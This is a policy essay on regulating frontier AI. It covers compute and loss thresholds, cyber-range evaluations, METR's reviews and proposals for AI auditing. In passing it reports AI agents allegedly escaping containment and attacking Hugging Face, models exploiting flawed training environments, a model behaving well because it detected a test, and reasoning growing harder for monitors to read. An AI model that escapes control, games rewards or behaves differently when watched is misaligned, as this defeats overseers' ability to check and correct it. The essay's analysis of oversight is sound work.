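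However, McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the LessWrong post, thinks that Mythos and Fable may have done so, and guesses that the models below it include several versions of Opus, a smaller model. Nesov also considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods that developers found in 2026 made each operation about three times as productive. A developer could then build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how a threshold that covers one year's best model can fail to cover an equally capable model the next year.

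Under California's SB 53, some of a company's leading models could therefore fall outside its safety framework. McCandlish said relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. This appears to be the July attack described in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked the platform for more than two days. A lower threshold might not cover every case like this, because most of SB 53's definition of a critical incident applies only once somebody has been harmed.

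Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his essay, he thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own progress. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute could therefore remain informative after the size of its largest run no longer is, which is a point in favour of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their spending.

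The disclosure also matters for treaties. backslashN worries that agreements which depend on monitoring large computer clusters will be harder to enforce if smaller clusters can train frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves more margin than most such agreements. But if the compute needed halved every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. A treaty that also slowed research into better methods would delay that point.

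### Should the threshold be 10²⁵?

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold would be 100 times too low and would cover developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, which would help the established laboratories against their competitors.

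McCandlish's post four days later is relevant to both parts of this objection. If many of Anthropic's leading models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, then a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than a factor of ten below the compute they used. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a Claude model may use less than 10²⁶ FLOP even when an equally capable rival model uses more. Lowering the threshold would then bring in the Claude model, while the rival model would already be covered.

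Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer a large amount, and training runs of that size keep getting cheaper. But a law that defined a "large developer" by revenue, as the state laws do, would exempt start-ups, so the objection about small firms is mainly an argument for pairing the compute threshold with a good test of company size. It is harder to exempt the less capable models of large companies, which is why the drafters of the European code worried about how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

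A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would apply to a new model equivalent to Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 surpassed with less than a tenth of the compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026. If the threshold only triggers an assessment, covering an ordinary model adds little burden, so the lower threshold looks better.

### Staying below a threshold on purpose

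The fact that a model falls below a threshold does not show that its developer was trying to avoid the rule. Anthropic attributes its low figures to better methods, and it would be odd for a company to keep its models below 10²⁶ on purpose and then ask legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. Some of the models also used considerably less than 10²⁶, which is further evidence against deliberate avoidance, because a developer that only wanted to escape the rule could stop just below the threshold.

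A better sign of avoidance would be a cluster of models just under the threshold and a gap just above it, like the cluster of French firms with 49 employees. Economists could look for the French cluster because France has records for every firm. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家, so outsiders would have to rely on their own rough estimates. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot distinguish 0.9 × 10²⁶ from 1.1 × 10²⁶.

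Developers also lose less by avoiding a compute threshold as methods improve. Heim and Koessler argued that compute was hard to game because a developer that used less of it would get a weaker model. If Kaplan is right that a company can stay at the frontier below 10²⁶, it would lose little by staying under the threshold. So far the duties above the threshold have been light, which limits the motive to avoid it. A rule that required a licence or banned training would give developers a much stronger motive.

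### A proposal to limit loss instead

Pretraining loss measures what a developer got from its compute, so it takes better methods into account. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text. Suppose that a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another:

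loss = (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.8, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, because with a good predictor, you need to store only the places where it was wrong. On this view, progress in prediction is the best guide to where AI is going. Pachocki proposes that developers use how well models predict text to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

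OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its codebase that it had kept out of their training. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心. The perplexities are calculated from those figures, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
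| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Small changes in loss can matter a lot. At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Pachocki gives several reasons for using loss as a measure. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it can still show improvement after models answer every question on a benchmark correctly. A fall in loss can be a sign of new abilities before anyone has designed a test for them. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, when OpenAI thinks some of the risks may appear.

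Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not pass the first limit until it had reached a concrete milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. In an interview that The Rupture Brief cites, Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a broader proposal on 30 November. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Their essay names no outside body that would verify compliance.

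Unlike the compute thresholds in current law, this number would be a limit that companies could exceed only after meeting a condition, so the standard of proof for the measure should be higher.

Companies might have little time to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Loss would have to fall another 0.032 from the level of OpenAI's unreleased model to reach 0.70. That would take about a year and a half at the old rate and two and a half months at the new one.

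The new rate is based on less than a year of models and may not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. The blogger doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan praised OpenAI for sharing its figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

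The most serious is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Those scores come from a company that disagrees with the proposal, but Epoch AI's public index shows almost the same result, with 137.2 for GPT-4.5 and 146.8 for o3.

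Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored slightly lower (175.8 against 177.4).

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A model that predicts text very well is probably very capable, but a model with a mediocre loss may be too, if its developer did enough reinforcement learning. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capability, because it is meant to ensure that the models it permits are not too dangerous.

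How much would a limit on loss slow progress? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Vladimir Ivanov measured each model's loss on the same recent texts and fitted a line that predicted its score on Epoch's index from its loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best scores for open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year:

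6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

If the same held for the leading companies, a fixed limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Plausible estimates of the remaining speed range from 35% to 75% of the original. At 6.9 points a year, companies under such a limit would take about two years to get from GPT-4o's score to o1's on Epoch's index.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. Progress there might slow less than the result suggests, because a company that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. But some of the improvement at equal loss may have come from developers of open-weight models learning from the outputs of stronger closed models. They would gain less from this if the limit also held back the closed models, so progress might slow more. Ivanov points out that halving the rate of progress could still be worthwhile.

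### A number that is cheap to spoil

The next drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse without making its product worse. It could change how quickly the training updates shrink near the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. It could also leave the test text in a format the model has rarely seen. According to 机器之心, Kaplan does not think developers would need to cheat deliberately. Once a worse number is useful to a company, many ordinary technical choices will tend to make it worse.

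The formula shows how little it takes. Suppose that a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer alters it so that it gives one token in every 100 a probability of only one in a million. Each of those tokens then contributes −ln(0.000001), or about 13.8:

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.83

The model would appear less advanced than GPT-6.2 Astra even though it still predicted the other 99% of tokens as well as before. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. An inspector would quickly notice either trick, but would find it much harder to recognise a slightly different training schedule as a trick.

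Kaplan contrasts this with a broad index of the finished model's ability. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company can deliberately raise it with almost no harm to its business. To lower its score on the index, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which an auditor is more likely to catch. Heim and Koessler made the same argument for compute, but it is stronger for the index because the index measures ability directly.

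Companies also lack a common scale for loss. Each measures it on its own code and in its own units, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 does not show that it is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761. For the same reason, a shared limit of 0.70 would be meaningless for Anthropic's models. thezvi adds that models divide text into tokens in different ways, which also changes the loss.

This problem seems easier to solve than the others. Ivanov adjusted for the different ways of dividing text and tested all 19 models on the same material. The type of material, such as code or web pages, made little difference. An outside body could test companies' closed models the same way, using a set of texts it kept secret. Until one does, a company can usefully compare its own models with one another, but not with a rival's.

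### Would a limit push developers towards something worse?

Kaplan also thinks that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to use smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes the essay's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path."

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to get high scores, and a badly designed training environment may give high scores for bad behaviour. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. With enough training, a model can find and exploit a mistake in one of them, and may then behave the same way in other settings. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

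Kaplan offers some evidence that better pretraining makes models safer. Four recent Claude models went through later training as one group, and Anthropic's automated audit then scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The models with larger and stronger pretraining scored better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

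Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the model most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison also doesn't match the choice that companies would face under a limit, because the four Claude models differ in ability as well as in pretraining. To learn which path is safer, researchers would need to compare two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and moderate reinforcement learning and the other with weaker pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning.

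OpenAI, however, worries that more pretraining could make models harder to monitor. Companies monitor reasoning models partly by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing any. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects pretraining to improve the models used as monitors as well, and judges it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning free. Neither company has settled which is riskier, and the answer matters because a limit that pushes developers toward a less safe method could do harm even if everyone obeyed it.

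### What loss is still good for

Kaplan objects to using pretraining loss as a limit but considers it an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes thinks loss is a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. For example, if a company trains two models with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and the newer one has a much lower loss, the company's methods have improved, but a compute threshold would treat both models the same.

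Loss also helps to show where progress is coming from. OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from GPT-4.5, so most of its gains in that period came from later training and longer reasoning. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. But the same fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that growth in Epoch index scores did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in loss did.

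A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss is poor evidence that it is safe, so loss would work better as a trigger than as a limit. A company could agree to begin dangerous-capability tests, or tighten its security, when a model's loss fell below a certain value. These measures would then start before reinforcement learning made the model more capable. Models with a higher loss would still need testing.

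Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things alongside it:

- the ability of the finished model, on a broad index such as Epoch's
- whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people still direct the work

The index would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o1, but it has weaknesses. A company gets the score only after training, so the index lacks the main advantage of compute and some of the advantage of loss. A general index is also a poor measure of any particular danger, since a model could gain ten points by improving at mathematics without getting better at biology. Test conditions affect the score too. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in publicly available configurations, so its chart does not compare the companies fairly.

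The measure of AI's contribution to research is the furthest from anything in current law. It concerns what happens inside a company before it releases a model, which loss does not measure. One company might use its model to write code that its researchers check, while another with an equally good model might use it to run experiments with hardly any supervision. Kaplan links this measure to a proposal by Amodei that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. The wait would give evaluators time to run the slower tests before the model was used to help build its successor.

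## Whether a regulator can verify an outcome

A waiting period gives evaluators more time, but that only helps if their tests can still tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Outcome requirements and evaluation cutoffs both depend on such tests. Officials can't enforce these rules unless someone can measure a model's abilities or the strength of its safeguards well enough to show that a developer has broken them. Volkswagen deceived regulators even though they knew exactly how to measure nitrogen oxide, and AI evaluators have no instrument that good.

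### Tests that models outgrow

Cyberattacks are among the easier dangers to test, because a model either takes over a network or fails to. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten, and also beat a simulated industrial control system in three of ten.

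The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, whereas this one had no planted way in and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. OpenAI's newest models beat it the first time the institute tested them:

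| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected the range to hold for much longer.

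The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder that needed 15 hours. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do, but not much evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version.

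The test worked as a trigger for action. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level.

A perfect score can't show how far a model exceeds a threshold. The next model will probably also succeed every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better. The two Astra models still differ in time and cost, with the newer one nearly three times as fast, but a rule that counted only successes would ignore that difference. Scores on Zero Energy also didn't rise gradually. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra passed every one it completed, so an official watching the scores would have seen no intermediate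 result that signaled a need to prepare.

Harder tests exist. Irregular, a testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on the FrontierCyber test, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves plenty of room to measure further improvement. On another test, ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, but only 39.0% on a rebuilt version that uses software flaws from the previous three months. If a law had set a cutoff of 50% on ExploitBench, the model would have exceeded it on the old version and fallen short on the new one. Someone would need evidence beyond the scores to decide what result on the new version represents the same danger as 50% on the old.

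The same thing is happening in tests of whether models can do AI research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. That judgement is reasonable, but a regulator could not compare it with a cutoff as it could a test result.

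By September, METR (2026) was assessing Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. As an evaluator's own tests run out, it has to rely more on the developer, which weakens the main reason for having an outside evaluator.

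### A best attempt and an ordinary one

A model's score on a single try can hide how reliable it is. Suppose that two models each average 95% on a test of 100 questions. The first always answers 90 of the questions correctly and gets each of the other ten right half the time. The second has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly, each time it tries. If the models must instead answer a question correctly five times in a row to earn a point, and each try is independent, their average scores become

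First model: 90 + 10 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 90

Second model: 100 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 77

A regulator who saw only the single-try score would think the two models were equally dependable, but the second would fail more than twice as many questions on the stricter test.

Whether a rule should look at a model's best attempts or its reliability depends on what the rule is for. A hacker needs to succeed only once. If a model breaks into a network in 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in three is

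1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

A safeguard has to work every time. One that blocks 97% of harmful requests looks good on a test, but if somebody sends ten such requests and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

A capability test should give weight to rare successes and a safety test to rare failures, so a single average score suits neither very well.

Rare failures are also expensive to find. To show with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Running that many is easy if each trial is a short question. At $168 a run, 3,000 attempts on a range like Zero Energy would cost about $500,000. The institute ran 12 attempts. Small samples may mislead. Under a cutoff of 50%, the later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, would have triggered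 a duty, and the earlier version, which succeeded in 3 of 10, would not. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the later version was really better.

### What a test fails to draw out

Even a well-designed test may understate what a model can do. People who use the model after its release may give it better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or more time than the testers did. The difference between a model's performance in a test and its performance when used as well as possible is called the elicitation gap.

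Zero Energy shows how much the time limit alone can affect a model's score. If the institute had stopped every run after five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 0 out of 12 instead of 12 out of 12. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least six of its 11 completed runs. An official who received only the scores from these shorter tests might have concluded that neither model posed much threat to a well-defended network.

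An outcome rule has to specify the effort behind a test as well as the score, much as the American brake standard specifies the road surface. But attackers don't have to follow the test conditions. A determined group might spend $5,000 where the testers spent $500, and cheaper computing will let more groups do so each year. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

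All these problems weaken a claim that a model is safe more than a claim that it is dangerous. A regulator can confirm a dangerous ability, such as taking over a network, by seeing it once, but has to infer its absence. If the model fails in testing, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too soon.

### A second opinion on a claim of safety

Even if no test can show that a model is safe, a developer can argue that it is, and an outside reviewer can check the argument. METR has reviewed several such arguments from Anthropic, and its reviews are the best evidence so far of how much such checking can achieve.

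In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not support this conclusion. Much of it came from a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded, and Anthropic had summarized one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the company's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

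That review found real mistakes, which supports having reviewers. But the other evidence was partly tests that the model failed, and newer models fail fewer of them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument is structured much like a safety case and rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. Several use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which makes them hard for an outsider to disprove. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

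METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methodology would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

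The doubt about methodology matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before an assessment there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. The method reports "low" in 95% of cases where the risk really is low, but also in 60% of cases where it is high. After a "low" result, the chance that the risk is low is

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

The assessment moved the estimate by only six points. If the method wrongly gave a "low" result in only 10% of high-risk cases, the estimate would be about 97%. Agreement between a company and its reviewer is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the method would give a "high" result when the risk is high.

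METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken. Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm, but the next model will be more capable, and models are becoming too capable for the tests that would show their limits. The models covered in Anthropic's August report included Mythos 5, whose abilities METR could not bound in June.

### Access without control of the evidence

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers with better access can learn more, and METR got better access for its next project.

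From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This access revealed that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two, which the public documents had obscured. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

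The data could not support a much firmer conclusion than "plausibly". According to Brinsa, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A rule that imposed a duty once the rate of progress doubled would be very hard to enforce with these figures, because the developer could defend 1.3, its critics could defend 3, and the regulator would have no measurement that proved either of them wrong.

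Outsiders can't check the work closely either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and indicate which findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, since instructions for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if misused. But the public and any regulator without its own access to the evidence have to trust METR's judgement.

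On 15 October Anthropic went further and announced that it was embedding six METR staff in the company. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that they have company hardware and desks and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

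Embedded assessors can see what a test at release would miss, such as how a company uses a model before the public knows it exists. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that broad access had let it state a limit on risk without the caveats in its earlier work. It also said that reviewing a company periodically looked much more promising than assessing one model at release. METR has an interest in saying so, but the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates supports its view.

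Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is badly misleading, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has given them. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

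The point about authority is the strongest. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank, whereas METR can only publish its criticism or leave. Its reviews have been blunter than one would expect from a captured assessor, so the social ties do not seem to have stopped it from criticizing companies. But the reviews are still voluntary, and a company that dislikes them could offer the next assessor less access.

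### What an auditor could check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning these private arrangements into a profession. Auditors would get deep, secure access to a company's models, training processes, records and staff. They would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted it.

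The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second would require more access and a view of the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so a regulator who relies on an audit must for now assume some honesty from the developer.

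To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, a practice that helped dangerous cladding reach Grenfell. Brundage and colleagues also want a public-interest body, like the one that oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts, to supervise AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Because a model or its safeguards can change within days, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

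Financial auditors, however, have accounting standards to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Ziosi and colleagues likewise find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI.

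Cotra's objection applies to some audits more than others. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the monitoring it promised, whether a red team spent the hours the company reported, or whether a missing survey answer was counted as a "no". These are questions of fact, mostly about how the company manages risk. When the auditor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, that judgment is an expert opinion. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards in the open, which is hard to reconcile with redactions like those in METR's November assessment.

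### Better than counting compute?

Supporters of outcome requirements can accept nearly all of this and still argue that measuring the right thing poorly is better than measuring compute precisely. Officials could not have learned from any compute figure that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra would succeed, that Anthropic's staff survey had faults, or that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Outside review revealed all of this, despite imperfect tests and incomplete evidence.

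Sceptics reply that knowledge is useful only to a regulator who can judge it. An official can compare a compute figure with a threshold, but may be unable to assess hundreds of pages about misalignment. The official will then tend to accept the developer's conclusion. METR's reviews partly support this argument. Three times the reviewers accepted that risk was low while finding serious faults in the report or the evidence, or doubting that a model was still below a threshold. A busy official could easily remember that the reviewers accepted the risk was low and forget their reservations.

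Much depends on what the law requires when the evidence is inadequate. If the developer had to prove that misalignment posed little risk, METR's October review suggests that Anthropic would have failed and might have had to withdraw models that METR thought were probably safe. If the government had to prove that the risk was high, it would have failed too. Officials would be under great pressure to leave a widely used product on the market if experts had told them it was probably safe. In practice, the burden of proof could then shift back to the government, even if the statute placed it on the developer.

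Deference is not inevitable, though, as the British institute shows. It is part of a government, employs people who can build a hard test, and had another agency review the design, so it could check OpenAI's "Critical" rating with its own experiment. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this took four days in November. The institute still needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the model before release with the safeguards off, but a law could require that cooperation. However, the institute was testing for a particular ability, and it could see the model break in. Nobody has yet designed an equivalent experiment for the claim that a company's models pose an acceptably low risk of catastrophe.

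## Whether safety margins for AI can be calibrated

Because engineers can't run an experiment to show that a new bridge will stand for a century, they chose a target reliability and derived from it a short list of safety factors that designers can apply with simple arithmetic. A committee could try the same approach for AI. It would set a tolerable yearly risk of catastrophe, work out how capable a model could be before exceeding that risk, and tell developers how much to add to a test result to allow for what the test missed. The European code of practice already calls for companies to leave an "appropriate" margin, and calibration would determine how large that margin should be.

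### What would need a factor

Structural engineers replaced the single safety factor with several partial factors so that each would cover one source of uncertainty. A safety rule for AI would need at least five partial factors.

| Uncertain quantity | What could go wrong | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | The score is a fluke, or the tasks differ from the real danger | Repeated runs and a second test |
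| Elicitation gap | Users get more out of the model than the testers did | Retests of old models with newer tools |
| Growth before the next test | Further training or better tools add ability | Past rates of improvement |
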